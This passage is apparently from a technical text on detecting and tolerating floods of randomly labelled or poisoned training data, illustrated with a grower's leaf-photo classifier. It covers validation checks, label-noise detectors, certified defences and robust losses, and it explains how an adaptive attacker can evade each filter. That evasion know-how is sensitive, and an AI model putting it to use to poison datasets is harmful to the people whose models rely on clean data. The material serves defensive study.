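The easiest check compares each sample with a schema, a list of what every field may contain. The grower's schema might require a readable image file, at least 200 pixels on each side, and a label that is either "healthy" or "diseased". *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al., 2019) describes a system at Google that looks for anomalies in data being fed into training. Hundreds of product teams used it to check several petabytes of data a day. One difficulty its developers faced was that machine-learning pipelines tend to keep running when the data take an unexpected form.

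*Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) treats such rules as unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers run on their code. Amazon's data-checking library, Deequ, is based on this work. *Deequ Data Quality Validation for Machine Learning Pipelines* describes how a pipeline can quarantine failing data and notify an engineer.

A schema alone stops none of the four kinds of flood, because the attacker knows the file format and the permitted labels. Range limits can help in special cases. A limit on how much neighbouring pixels may differ would exclude static, and a limit on message length would have stopped the SpamBayes dictionary attack in its original form, although the attacker could then split the dictionary across more messages.

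Software can also learn the rules from existing data, but then the data must be clean. In *WAPP*, the firewall's learned rules for a username field failed once 0.5% of its training requests were malicious. The rules for a free-text field let attacks through even without poisoning, presumably because legitimate free text varies so much. Photographs have the same problem, since almost any picture is a valid file.

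A search for duplicates takes only slightly more work. Suppose the attacker copies each of the grower's 1,000 photographs nine times and labels each copy by coin toss. All nine copies of a photograph have a 1 in 512 chance of matching the original label, so about 998 of the 1,000 photographs will appear with contradictory labels. Exact comparison misses copies that the attacker has cropped or mirrored, though fingerprints based on an image's general appearance can find many of them. The search finds nothing if the attacker uses new photographs. The grower must also make an exception for photographs she has deliberately sent to several annotators.

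### Volume and label proportions

Deequ can use past measurements to set thresholds for new measurements. If the upload page normally receives 50 photographs a week, such a threshold would flag 9,000 arriving at once, but it might not flag the same number spread over many months.

Checking label proportions can reveal a flood of samples that all have the same label, but a mild skew is harder to interpret. In a batch of 9,000, chance moves the proportion by only about half a percentage point, so a rise from 50% to 56% "healthy" is statistically clear. However, a greenhouse with slightly fewer sick plants would produce the same figure.

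Labelling by coin toss can also give an attacker away. If 80% of the grower's leaves are usually healthy, a batch with equal numbers of both labels will look wrong. An attacker who knows or can guess the usual proportion can avoid this by marking a random 80% of his leaves "healthy", and the labels will be just as uninformative.

### Comparing new inputs with accepted ones

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same source. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single measurement, such as the brightness of a photograph, by finding the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With 1,000 accepted photographs and 400 new ones, a gap of about 8 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. With a million in each group, a gap of 0.2 points is significant. On large datasets, the grower therefore needs to decide how large a difference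 must be to matter to her, or harmless changes will constantly set off alarms.

Brightness can't be used to tell a shoe from a leaf, but she can pass each photograph through a network already trained on other images and use its internal features, which place similar pictures close together. The outlier score might be the distance from a new photograph to its nearest accepted neighbour. If she sets the limit so that 99% of accepted photographs pass, about four photographs in a clean batch of 400 will exceed it. If the batch contains shoes, cars or static, nearly all 400 should exceed it. If it contains real leaves with wrong labels, only about four will, because the photographs themselves are what she expects.

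The accepted photographs used to fit the detector must not include the flood. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) calls outlier removal brittle because its scores depend on training data, or a model, that the poison may already have influenced. If the grower fitted her detector to 1,000 images of leaves and 9,000 of static, the leaves would be the outliers.

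Outlier scores are also poor at detecting images that an attacker has altered only slightly. *Witches' Brew* (2020) tested a filter on such images from CIFAR-10. On average, 248 of every 500 images the filter removed were poisoned, compared with the 200 expected from removing images at random.

### Filters for text

Gibberish is easier to recognise than a random label, because a language model can measure how predictable a document is. The usual measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A loss of 3 on ordinary text gives a perplexity of about 20, while tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 have a perplexity of at least 50,000. Any reasonable perplexity limit will therefore exclude a document made entirely of such tokens.

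Scattered noise is harder to detect. If 5% of the tokens in an ordinary document are random and the rest remain as predictable as before, perplexity rises only from about 20 to 30, a level that an unusual but useful document could also reach. Noise from a small vocabulary can even look too predictable. If a document contains only five tokens, all equally often, and a model's predictions reflect this after the start of the document, its perplexity on the rest will be about 5. A filter for the noise that made language models diverge would therefore need a lower perplexity limit as well as an upper one.

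Quality filters use rules about repetition, symbols and sentence length, or a classifier trained on examples of good and bad text. They can remove neglected web pages, but they may also remove poetry, tables and rare dialects. Neither kind of filter will detect an instruction-tuning set in which every answer is fluent but belongs to another question. To find mismatched answers, a developer can compare the model's loss on each answer with and without its question. Including the question usually lowers the loss if it belongs with the answer, but should lower it little or not at all if it was chosen at random.

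### The agreement test

The same idea works for photographs. Suppose the grower now sorts leaves into ten equally common conditions and already has a model that is 90% accurate. She draws 400 photographs at random from a new batch, classifies them with the model and counts how many predictions match the labels.

In a clean batch, she should find about 360 matches, with a standard deviation of 6. In a batch with random labels, each label has a one-in-ten chance of matching whatever the model predicts, so she should find about 40, with the same standard deviation. These results are too far apart to confuse. The test also works with a weak model. One that is only 30% accurate would match about 120 labels in a clean batch, still far more than 40.

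If half of the 400 samples are random, the expected number of matches is 180 from the clean half and 20 from the random half, or 200 in total. In general, if the model's usual accuracy is A, the observed agreement is O and there are K equally common classes, the estimated share of random labels in the batch is

r = (A − O)/(A − 1/K).

Here, (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.1) gives 50%. If the grower rejects batches with fewer than 342 matches, three standard deviations below the expected number, she will reject about one clean batch in 700. A batch with about 5.6% random labels will have an even chance of passing. Smaller amounts may go undetected, but they do little harm.

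The overall match between predictions and labels can mislead when one class is much more common. Suppose 90% of leaves are healthy, the rest are diseased, and the model is right 90% of the time on each class. Its predictions should match 360 of 400 labels in a clean batch, but they will also match about 328 in a batch labelled entirely "healthy". The grower can get a clearer answer by grouping the leaves by predicted class. In a clean batch, about half of the 72 leaves predicted to be diseased will be labelled diseased, compared with about 1% of the 328 predicted to be healthy. If the labels are uninformative, the proportion will be roughly the same in both groups.

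The table shows which floods each check can find, assuming that the flood arrives as a separate batch of valid files and that any random labels follow the usual class proportions.

| Check | Static | Shoes and cars | Real leaves, random labels | Real leaves, one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | No | No | No | No |
| Duplicate search | If copied | If copied | If copied | If copied |
| Volume | If sudden | If sudden | If sudden | If sudden |
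| Label proportions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Two-sample test on inputs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outlier scores | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agreement between labels and predictions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A new task with no existing model

If the grower doesn't already have a trained model, she can test whether the photographs in the batch predict their labels. She trains a simple classifier on part of the batch and tests it on the rest. If the labels are independent of the photographs, no classifier can be expected to do better than always guessing the most common label. For example, if she has 4,000 photographs in ten equally common classes, trains on 3,600 and tests on the other 400, a randomly labelled batch should again produce about 40 matches.

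She should first remove duplicates, because a photograph that appears in both parts with the same label would raise the score without showing any general pattern. She can then shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure 99 times to see what scores chance alone produces. If the real labels were uninformative, they would have a 1% chance of scoring higher than all 99 shuffled sets.

The platform built by Schelter and colleagues includes a related measure that estimates how predictable one column of a table is. They intended it for data quality in general. Nobody appears to have published a test of it against floods, so the case for both label tests rests on arithmetic.

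The result is also harder to interpret than agreement with a known model. Suppose half of the labels are random and the classifier still identifies 40% of leaves correctly. It will match about 100 of the 400 held-out labels, well above chance. A clean batch for a difficult task might give the same score if the classifier were 25% accurate. A score above chance therefore shows that some of the labels are informative, but not how many. If the score is no better than chance, the batch may only be too small or the classifier too simple. Checking a few dozen labels by hand would distinguish these cases.

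### Certified limits on damage

Experiments cannot cover every attack that might get past a filter, so Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated an approximate upper limit on the damage from any attack on a particular dataset. They studied linear SVMs and assumed an attacker who knows everything about the data and defence and can add α poisoned samples per clean one.

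Their defender first removes samples that are too far from the centre of their labelled class. A "sphere" filter measures the distance in every direction, while a "slab" filter measures it along the line between the two class centres. The defender then trains on whatever is left. For any fixed model θ, the average clean loss plus the loss from the poison is at most

U(θ) = clean loss of θ + α × (largest loss of θ on any sample the filter permits).

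Training chooses the model with the lowest total loss, so that model's total loss can't be higher than U(θ) for any θ. The researchers searched for the θ with the lowest limit by repeatedly finding the worst permitted sample and adjusting the model to reduce its loss on that sample. The samples they found also form an attack, which shows how close the limit is to the damage an attacker could cause.

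When the filter knew the true class centres, it worked well on two image tasks, telling the digit 1 from 7 and dogs from fish. At α = 0.3, the certified upper limits on test error were 7% for digits and 10% for animals, and none of the attacks tested raised the error above 4%. Film reviews from IMDB were much easier to attack. Poison at α = 0.03 raised the error from 12% to 23%, even when the filter knew the true centres. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the reviews' 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to the task, which gave the attacker many ways to make poison that passed the filter.

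A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may contain poison. With centres calculated this way and α = 0.3, attacks raised the error from 1% to 40% on digits and from 1% to 22% on animals. The poison moved the centres, so the filter kept samples it would otherwise have removed. A coin-toss flood instead draws the centres together. With two equally common classes and α = 9, they end up a tenth of their original distance apart, so a mislabelled leaf no longer looks far from its labelled class.

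These certificates assume that the dataset is large enough for training and test errors to be close, that the filter removes little important clean data, and that the loss is convex. The calculation also needs the clean data, so it can help evaluate a defence at the design stage but can't certify a dataset that has already received unknown uploads.

### Poison placed inside the filters

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters that defenders could build from the poisoned data. Two were versions of the sphere and slab filters. The others flagged samples with a high training loss, samples far from their nearest neighbours, and samples that didn't fit the main directions of variation in the data. Each filter removed the most anomalous 5% of each class.

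Adding three poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones raised a spam classifier's error on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%. On IMDB reviews, the same proportion raised classification error from 12% to 29%. The attacker looked for the most damaging samples that would still pass the filters, and placed them close together. A sample in a tight group has near neighbours, so it doesn't look isolated, and the group can shift the model until the training loss on those samples is low.

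Flipping labels alone raised the error by only about two percentage points, which agrees with the earlier evidence that ordinary mislabelled samples do little harm at low volumes. Koh and colleagues point out that anomaly detectors suit noise whose samples arise independently, whereas an attacker can coordinate the samples. Random labels are independent, but an input filter still can't detect them when the inputs are real leaves.

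Filters that remove a fixed share of samples also remove too little when most of the data is uninformative. At α = 9, a filter that removed 5% of the grower's 10,000 samples would leave 8,500 of the 9,000 uninformative ones even if it made no mistakes. The noise share would fall only from 90% to 89.5%. A defender facing a possible flood must therefore be willing to reject an entire batch.

### When the flooder adapts

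If an outlier test catches an attacker's images of static, the attacker can switch to images of shoes, and then to photographs of real leaves. Each change makes the inputs look more like clean data, but the dilution experiments by Rolnick and colleagues showed that it also makes the samples more harmful. An input filter may therefore lead a persistent attacker to use the most harmful kind of sample.

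The agreement test has the opposite effect, because he can raise agreement only by making the labels informative. If he keeps random labels to 5% of each batch so that most batches pass, he will need 180,000 photographs to include 9,000 random labels, and the other 171,000 must be labelled correctly. Added to the grower's original 1,000, these would lower α to about 0.05, and she would probably end up with a better model than before. She should choose the 400 test photographs at random after the upload is complete, because otherwise he could put his correctly labelled ones where she will look.

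The attacker can do more harm by choosing labels deliberately instead of at random. A batch of 3,000 photographs could include 101 diseased leaves with one particular look, all marked "healthy", and 2,899 correctly labelled leaves of other kinds. This batch would usually pass a test of overall agreement, yet the 101 wrong labels would outvote 100 clean photographs of that look. The grower can reduce the risk by measuring agreement separately for each look, but she will have few photographs of rare looks to judge by. An attacker who can query her model could also copy its predictions, including its mistakes. Agreement would then be close to 400 out of 400 instead of 360, so an unusually high score deserves attention too.

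All of these comparisons depend on the accepted data. Koh and colleagues warn that an attacker may compromise the trusted data too, and note that a defender with enough of it could avoid the problem by training on it alone. The agreement test needs less trusted data, because a few hundred verified photographs may be enough to train a weak model that can recognise a random batch, even if they are too few for the grower's real task.

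### Rare cases and real change

Strict checks also reject good data. If the grower runs ten independent checks, each with a 1% rate of false alarms, almost 10% of clean batches will fail at least one. With 50 clean batches a year, about five would fail. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* describes the same difficulty in systems that retrain frequently, where blocking too many batches leaves an outdated model in use and blocking too few lets broken data through.

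Filters that remove individual outliers disproportionately remove rare cases. Suppose ten of the grower's 1,000 clean photographs show an unusual disease. A filter that deletes the strangest 5% will remove 50 photographs, and all ten could be among them. Overall accuracy would fall by at most about one percentage point, but the model would never learn to recognise the disease. She should therefore have someone examine unusual photographs before she deletes them.

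A new camera, a new tomato variety or a wet summer will also shift the inputs, and perhaps the label proportions. She can't turn off the alarms, because even subtle changes in input data can make an algorithm behave unpredictably, as Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues note in *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*.

A legitimate change in the data can look like label noise in the agreement test. If photographs from a new camera reduce the ten-class model's accuracy from 90% to 70%, the formula will wrongly estimate that 25% of the labels are random. The pathologist can find the cause by checking 50 of the labels. About 39 will be correct if a quarter of the labels really are random, and nearly all 50 will be correct if the new camera caused the drop.

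A new disease causes a similar drop in agreement, because the old model has no category for it. The held-out test helps here, since a classifier trained on part of the batch can learn the new category and predict it in the rest. If the labels disagree with the old model but pass the held-out test, the batch may contain the examples the grower needs. The labels could also be consistently wrong, so the pathologist should still look at some of the leaves before she accepts the batch.

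## Finding uninformative samples with a model

If the grower has already mixed the uploads with her own photographs, she can still train a model on everything and look for labels that conflict with what the model learned from the rest. This finds only wrong labels, and half of the labels in a coin-toss flood are right by chance. At α = 9, a perfect detector would therefore remove 4,500 of the 9,000 added photographs and leave her with 5,500 correctly labelled photographs in total.

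### Ranking samples by loss

The simplest method is to calculate the loss on each training sample and inspect those with the highest losses. Suppose there are two classes and α is 0.25, so 10% of the labels are wrong. A model that fits the label frequencies and has memorised nothing gives the correct label a probability of 90%. The loss is then 0.11 for a correct label and 2.30 for a wrong one, so the two groups are easy to separate.

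The ranking has to use losses from the part of training when the network has learned the shared pattern but not the individual labels. Once it has memorised everything, wrong labels have low losses too. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) showed this on human-activity data with 20% wrong labels. When as many samples were flagged as there were wrong labels, ranking by the loss at the end of training missed 34% of the wrong labels, while ranking by the average loss over all epochs missed 5.5%.

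### The area under the margin

*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) also averages over training, but uses a different score. A network calculates a number called a logit for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. The margin is the logit of the given label minus the highest logit among the other classes. Averaging it over T epochs gives the area under the margin, or AUM:

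AUM = (1/T) Σ_t [z_y(t) − max_{k≠y} z_k(t)],

where z_k(t) is the logit of class k at epoch t and y is the given label.

Suppose a diseased leaf is labelled "healthy" and its margins over five epochs are −1, −3, −4, −2 and +1. By the last epoch the network has memorised the label, but the AUM is still −1.8. A correctly labelled leaf with margins of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 5 has an AUM of 3.6.

The best cut-off varies between datasets, so the method uses deliberately mislabelled "threshold samples" to find it. The grower picks some photographs at random and labels them as a class that doesn't exist, such as "type 3". Nothing in the photographs corresponds to this label, so the network can fit it only by memorising. She then treats any other sample with a similar or lower AUM as mislabelled. She has to train again with a different selection to score the threshold samples under their original labels.

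### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method that also estimates how many labels are wrong. It is the basis of the free software package Cleanlab. The method assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true class, which is the case for a coin-toss flood with the same mixture of leaves as the clean data. The steps are as follows:

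1. Divide the data into, say, five parts. Train a model on four and use it to predict the fifth, then repeat until every sample has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. These are called out-of-sample probabilities.
2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the samples labelled with it.
3. Assign each sample to the class whose threshold its probability reaches. If it reaches more than one, choose the most probable class. If it reaches none, leave the sample out of the count.
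4. Enter the results in a matrix with a row for each given label and a column for each assigned class. Scale each row to match the number of samples with that label.
5. For each label, remove as many samples as the matrix estimates to be wrong, starting with those whose given label has the lowest probability. Then retrain on the rest.

Suppose the grower has 100 photographs with each label, and the models give these probabilities:

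| Given label | Photographs | Probability of "diseased" | Probability of "healthy" | Assigned class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 70 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Diseased |
| Diseased | 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 | None |
| Diseased | 20 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Healthy |
| Healthy | 80 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Healthy |
| Healthy | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| Healthy | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Diseased |

The threshold is 0.71 for "diseased" and 0.70 for "healthy". Scaling changes the counts in the "diseased" row from 70 and 20 to 78 and 22, and those in the "healthy" row from 10 and 80 to 11 and 89. She therefore removes 22 photographs labelled "diseased" and 11 labelled "healthy". The models confidently assign 30 of these to the other class. The remaining three come from the doubtful groups, and their labels may well be correct.

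Step 5 is one of several removal rules that Northcutt and colleagues' framework allows. With five parts, the method needs five training runs before the final one. Pickler and colleagues question whether the extra training runs are worthwhile, because out-of-sample predictions did not consistently improve detection in their tests.

### Results on random label errors

Müller (2022), in *Integrity and Correctness of Machine Learning Data*, treats careless labelling and an adversary who changes labels at random as the same detection problem, and deals separately with attackers who choose particular samples to do the most damage. The results below concern random or accidental errors. In the random cases, the researchers replaced labels instead of adding samples.

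The table shows how well four methods did in the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are mislabelled, and recall is the share of mislabelled samples that the method flags. The two are equal here because the researchers flagged as many samples as there were mislabelled samples. A real defender would have to estimate that number.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% wrong at random | CIFAR-10, 50% wrong at random | Clothing1M, 38% wrong by accident | Food-101N, 19% wrong by accident |
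|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the end of training | 91.0% | 91.5% | 67.7% | 56.2% |
| Average loss | 92.5% | 94.0% | 67.9% | 63.8% |
| Area under the margin | 92.9% | 94.4% | 70.9% | 62.3% |
| Confident learning, removal by class | 90.7% | 90.7% | 61.6% | 55.3% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 50% | 38% | 19% |

Clothing1M and Food-101N contain photographs with naturally occurring label errors. These are harder to detect than random errors, probably because the wrong class is often similar to the right one. The most reliable method overall averaged the predicted probabilities over all epochs and then calculated the margin. It was close to the best on random errors and found 71.6% of the wrong labels in Clothing1M.

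Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026), in *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*, tested confident learning, the area under the margin and TopoFilter on two sets of satellite and aerial images. TopoFilter keeps samples that form large connected groups with others of the same label in the network's internal features. Precision and recall ranged from about 40% to nearly 100%. Confident learning had the lowest recall in 23 of 24 settings, but it best estimated the total share of wrong labels, which is useful for gauging the size of a suspected flood of bad samples.

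### How precision changes with the noise share

Suppose a detector flags 90% of wrong labels and 10% of correct ones, whatever the noise share. With ten classes and uniformly random labels in the flood, a share w = 0.9ρ of all labels is wrong, and the precision is

0.9w / [0.9w + 0.1(1 − w)].

| Noise share ρ | Wrong labels before cleaning | Precision | Wrong labels after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
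| 5% | 4.5% | 30% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 66% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 45% | 88% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 81% | 97% | 32% |

Precision rises as more of the labels are wrong, because there are more wrong labels to find and fewer correct ones to flag by mistake. At ρ = 90%, even random flagging would have a precision of 81%. The last column is therefore a better guide to the result than precision. After a flood with α = 9, a detector with 97% precision leaves a training set in which about a third of the labels are wrong.

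Real error rates also change with the share of wrong labels. In *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on CIFAR-10 with 5% to 40% of the labels changed to random wrong ones. As that share increased, precision rose from 53% to 72% and recall fell from 94% to 90%. These figures imply that the share of correct labels flagged by mistake rose from about 4% to 23%. In Pickler and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests of the area under the margin, the share of correct labels flagged by mistake rose from 1.8% to 5.6% as wrong labels increased from 20% to 50%.

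Fang and colleagues used a small network for the Cleanlab predictions, so a stronger one might have done better. Their own method combines disagreement with neighbouring samples, distance from the nearest cluster centre and, in one version, the average prediction error during training. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 5% wrong labels, a version without the prediction error caught over 99% of the mislabelled images, but only 20% of the images it removed were mislabelled. With roughly 130,000 training images, that means discarding about 25,000 good ones to remove 6,500 bad ones. In several of their tests with little noise, accuracy fell after retraining, which they attribute partly to losing informative hard samples.

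### When most of the data is noise

Few detection studies test noise levels as high as those produced by a very large volume of uninformative samples. Kröber and colleagues tested up to 70% wrong labels, which corresponds to α = 3.5 with ten classes and uniform errors. Cleaning improved accuracy by an average of 11.2 percentage points when 30% of the labels were wrong and 15.5 points when 50% were, but only 4.1 points at 70%. In some cases at 70%, cleaning left less than a tenth of the training set, and the retrained networks overfitted what remained. Pickler and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which most detectors did no better than chance on a Clothing1M class with 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones.

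The detecting model has to train on the uninformative samples too, which brings the scores of correct and wrong labels closer together. With two classes and α = 9, a model that fits the label frequencies has a loss of 0.60 on a correct label and 0.80 on a wrong one. The difference between the two logits is only 0.2, compared with 2.2 at α = 0.25. If random errors in training add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to that difference, the model will give the wrong label a higher score for about 16% of leaves at α = 9 and almost none at α = 0.25.

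Confident learning handles part of this problem because its thresholds fall with the predicted probabilities. At α = 9, a model that fits the frequencies assigns the true class a probability of 55%, and the threshold is 50.5%. A fixed threshold of 90% would leave every sample unassigned. However, a prediction error of five percentage points would be enough to put a leaf below the 50.5% threshold.

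Comparing samples with threshold samples works only if the invented class is about as large as the real ones. In the same model, a wrong label has a margin of −0.2. If only 5% of the training set carries the invented label "type 3", the threshold samples have a margin of about −2.3, so almost every wrong label in the flood looks acceptable.

Filtering can also make the model's mistakes permanent. Suppose a model trained on the grower's 10,000 flooded photographs is right about 80% of leaves, and she removes every photograph whose label disagrees with its prediction. She keeps 800 clean photographs and 4,500 from the flood. The share of wrong labels falls from 45% to 17%, but all 900 remaining wrong labels belong to the kinds of leaf that the model misclassified, and those kinds have no correct labels left. Before filtering, 55% of their labels were correct, so a better model could still have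 learned to recognise them. Rare diseases are the most likely to lose their correct labels this way.

If the grower has upload records, she can run the agreement test on each account instead of judging photographs one at a time. Over 400 photographs, a model with only 60% accuracy on photographs it didn't train on would be enough to distinguish a careful contributor from one who labels at random, although the scores of individual photographs overlap heavily. Holding out each account's photographs together prevents copies within the account from raising its score.

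### Measuring a sample's effect on accuracy

With a trusted set, the grower can test whether data help or harm the model, regardless of their labels. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), a defence first proposed for spam filters, trains one model without a candidate batch and another with it. If the second model performs clearly worse on the trusted set, the grower rejects the batch.

Suppose adding a batch reduces the number of correct answers on 200 trusted photographs from 180 to 160. If the models trained with and without the batch disagree on 30 photographs, chance would typically produce a difference of five or six, so a loss of 20 is convincing evidence of harm but a loss of two is not. An attacker could divide his samples into small batches that each do too little harm to fail the test. The grower can respond by also comparing her current model with one trained before any of the recent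 batches arrived.

RONI needs one extra training run per batch. Testing 10,000 photographs separately would take 10,000 runs, and each photograph's effect would be too small to measure. The result also depends on what else is in the training set, so a second batch of good photographs may appear useless if the first already covers the same leaves.

A batch's Data Shapley value is its average contribution to the model's score over every order in which the batches could arrive. Suppose batches A and B are clean and C is a flood of uninformative samples. With no data, the model guesses and scores 50% on the trusted set. It scores 90% with A or B alone, 94% with both, 50% with C alone, 80% with C and one clean batch, and 86% with all three. C comes first in two of the six possible orders and leaves the score unchanged. It comes second in two, lowering the score by 10 points, and last in two, lowering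 it by 8. Its Shapley value is −6 points, while A and B each have a value of 21 points. The three values add up to 36 points, the total improvement over guessing.

The number of orders grows so quickly that anyone using the method on real data has to sample them. If each training run takes a minute, 100 random orders of 10,000 individual photographs would take a million runs, or nearly two years. The same number of orders for 20 contributors would take 2,000 runs, or about 33 hours.

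Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a sample without retraining. If g is the gradient of the loss on that sample, g_T is the average gradient on the trusted set and n is the number of training samples, removing the sample changes the trusted loss by about

(1/n) g_Tᵀ H⁻¹ g.

H is the Hessian, a matrix describing how the training loss curves as the weights change. A negative result means the model would be better without the sample. The calculation needs only one trained model, but H has an entry for every pair of weights. For a network with 1.65 million weights, that is 2.7 trillion entries, so people have to approximate H. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the change is small. The second assumption may hold when removing one photograph in 10,000, but it doesn't when removing uninformative samples that make up 90% of the data.

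### SAGE and targeted poison

*SAGE* addresses crafted images that keep their correct labels, so a search for wrong labels would miss them. It compares each training image with a small set of images that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, this set contained 20 clean images (two from each class) and two poisoned ones.

A network trained on a separate dataset converts every image into a list of features. The poison score of image i is a weighted average over the verified images j:

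ĝ_i = Σ_j exp(τs_ij) g_j / Σ_j exp(τs_ij),

where s_ij is the cosine similarity between the two images' features, and g_j is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The scale τ controls how strongly the nearest examples dominate. The defender removes any image with a score of at least 0.5. For example, if τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones, its score is 0.83. If its similarity to the poisoned examples is only 0.7, the score is 0.27.

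The researchers tested three attacks, each meant to make the model misclassify one chosen image. On CIFAR-10, the method found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images among 50,000, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean, but the method discarded no more than 2% of the training set. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images. Against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate from around 90% to between 13% and 46%. Training the feature network took about 30 minutes, and checking 50,000 images took four minutes.

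None of these tests used random labels. The score depends on the image, not its label, so if an attacker copies one of the grower's photographs and changes the label, the copy gets the same score as the original. The method could plausibly recognise static or shoes after an expert had verified a few examples, but it cannot detect an in-distribution flood.

Random labels are easier to verify than crafted poison. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. The grower's pathologist, by contrast, should spot most leaves labelled with the wrong diagnosis.

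### Signs in a finished model

Sometimes a developer will suspect that the training data contains many uninformative samples only after training a model. One sign is that the model has low confidence even on easy cases. A large volume of randomly labelled samples would explain this, but so would heavy regularisation, too little training or a later adjustment to the model's probabilities. The sign is also missing from a network that has memorised the random labels, because such a network can be very confident and wrong.

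Another sign is training accuracy far above accuracy on the trusted set, which suggests memorisation. Ordinary overfitting on a small clean dataset also produces a gap, although usually a smaller one. Less commonly, the gap runs the other way. If the model agrees with only 55% of its training labels but 95% of the trusted ones, it has probably learned the real pattern from data with many wrong labels. Before concluding this, the grower should rule out simpler causes, such as a trusted set of easy cases or training scores measured on cropped or distorted photographs.

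She may also notice that a new model does worse on the trusted set than last month's. A flood of uninformative samples could cause this, but so could a software fault or a batch of poor photographs.

Even all three signs don't prove an attack, because a careless annotator who guesses every label leaves the same traces as a hostile one. The model's behaviour can show that the labels were poor. To find out whether that was deliberate, the grower needs evidence about the source, such as upload times, linked accounts or a contributor whose labels were accurate until he passed her checks.

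### Retraining or unlearning

Once the grower has identified the bad photographs, the most dependable remedy is to delete them and train again from scratch. The new model can't contain anything learned from the deleted photographs, though it will still learn from any that she missed. Retraining is also faster after a large flood. If she deletes 9,000 of 10,000 photographs, each pass over the data takes a tenth as long.

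Corrective unlearning tries to remove the effect of bad samples from a trained model without repeating the whole training run. A common approach is to adjust the weights so that the loss rises on the bad samples and stays low on the good ones. This could save a lot of computation when the model is very large and the bad samples are a tiny part of its data. The saving mostly disappears when the bad samples make up 90% of the data, and the grower can't be sure that the adjusted model matches one that never saw them.

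Unlearning is also poorly suited to random labels. Raising the loss on a whole coin-toss flood pushes the model away from correct answers as well as wrong ones. Backdoor samples share a trigger, so weakening the model's response to some of them may weaken it for the rest, but random labels have no such common feature. If the grower identifies only 3,000 of the 9,000 flooded photographs, unlearning those is unlikely to make the model forget the labels it memorised for the other 6,000.

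## Training methods that tolerate uninformative samples

A developer who can't find the random labels can still change how the model learns from them. Early stopping, larger batches and lower learning rates all help somewhat. Researchers have also designed loss functions, corrections and selection rules for data with wrong labels, mostly with accidental errors in mind. None of the accuracy figures below comes from a test against an attacker.

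### Symmetric losses

Let L(f(x), k) be the loss of a model f on input x if the label is k, and let R(f) be its average loss on clean data. A loss is symmetric if its sum over all K labels is the same constant C whatever the model predicts. For an in-distribution flood with uniformly random labels, the average loss on the flooded data is

R_ρ(f) = (1 − ρ)R(f) + ρ E[(1/K) Σ_k L(f(x), k)]

= (1 − ρ)R(f) + ρC/K,

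so for any two models f and g,

R_ρ(f) − R_ρ(g) = (1 − ρ)[R(f) − R(g)].

The flood shrinks the difference between two models but never reverses it, so the best model on clean data is also best on flooded data. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) proves this for any wrong-label rate below (K − 1)/K, which covers every finite flood ratio. The version above, in terms of ρ, follows *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026).

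A loss is symmetric if its sum over all possible labels is the same whatever the model predicts. Cross-entropy isn't symmetric, because with two classes its sum is 1.39 if the model gives each a probability of 50%, but 4.6 if it gives them 99% and 1%. Random labels therefore favour less confident predictions. Mean absolute error (MAE), which is symmetric, adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, which counts as 1 for the given class and 0 for the others. If the model gives the labelled class probability u, the loss is 2 − 2u. Because the probabilities add up to one, the sum over all K classes is always 2K − 2.

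A flexible network can also reach the right answers with cross-entropy, as Priebe and colleagues proved. The result for symmetric losses is stronger because it also covers simple models. In the earlier example of two leaf measurements, logistic regression misclassified half the leaves. With MAE, a very large first weight and a second weight of zero bring the clean loss close to zero, so these weights also nearly minimize the loss on the flooded data. However, MAE isn't convex, so training might not find them.

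The proof depends on uniform labels. If every sample in the flood is labelled "healthy", the extra term is ρ times the loss on that one label, which is lowest for a model that always answers "healthy". A second theorem by Ghosh and colleagues covers errors that depend on the true class. It requires samples of each class to have the correct label more often than any one wrong label, which for a single-label flood means α below 1. *Asymmetric* losses, which *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) reviews, tolerate more general noise, but only while clean samples outnumber noisy ones.

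### Mean absolute error and generalised cross-entropy

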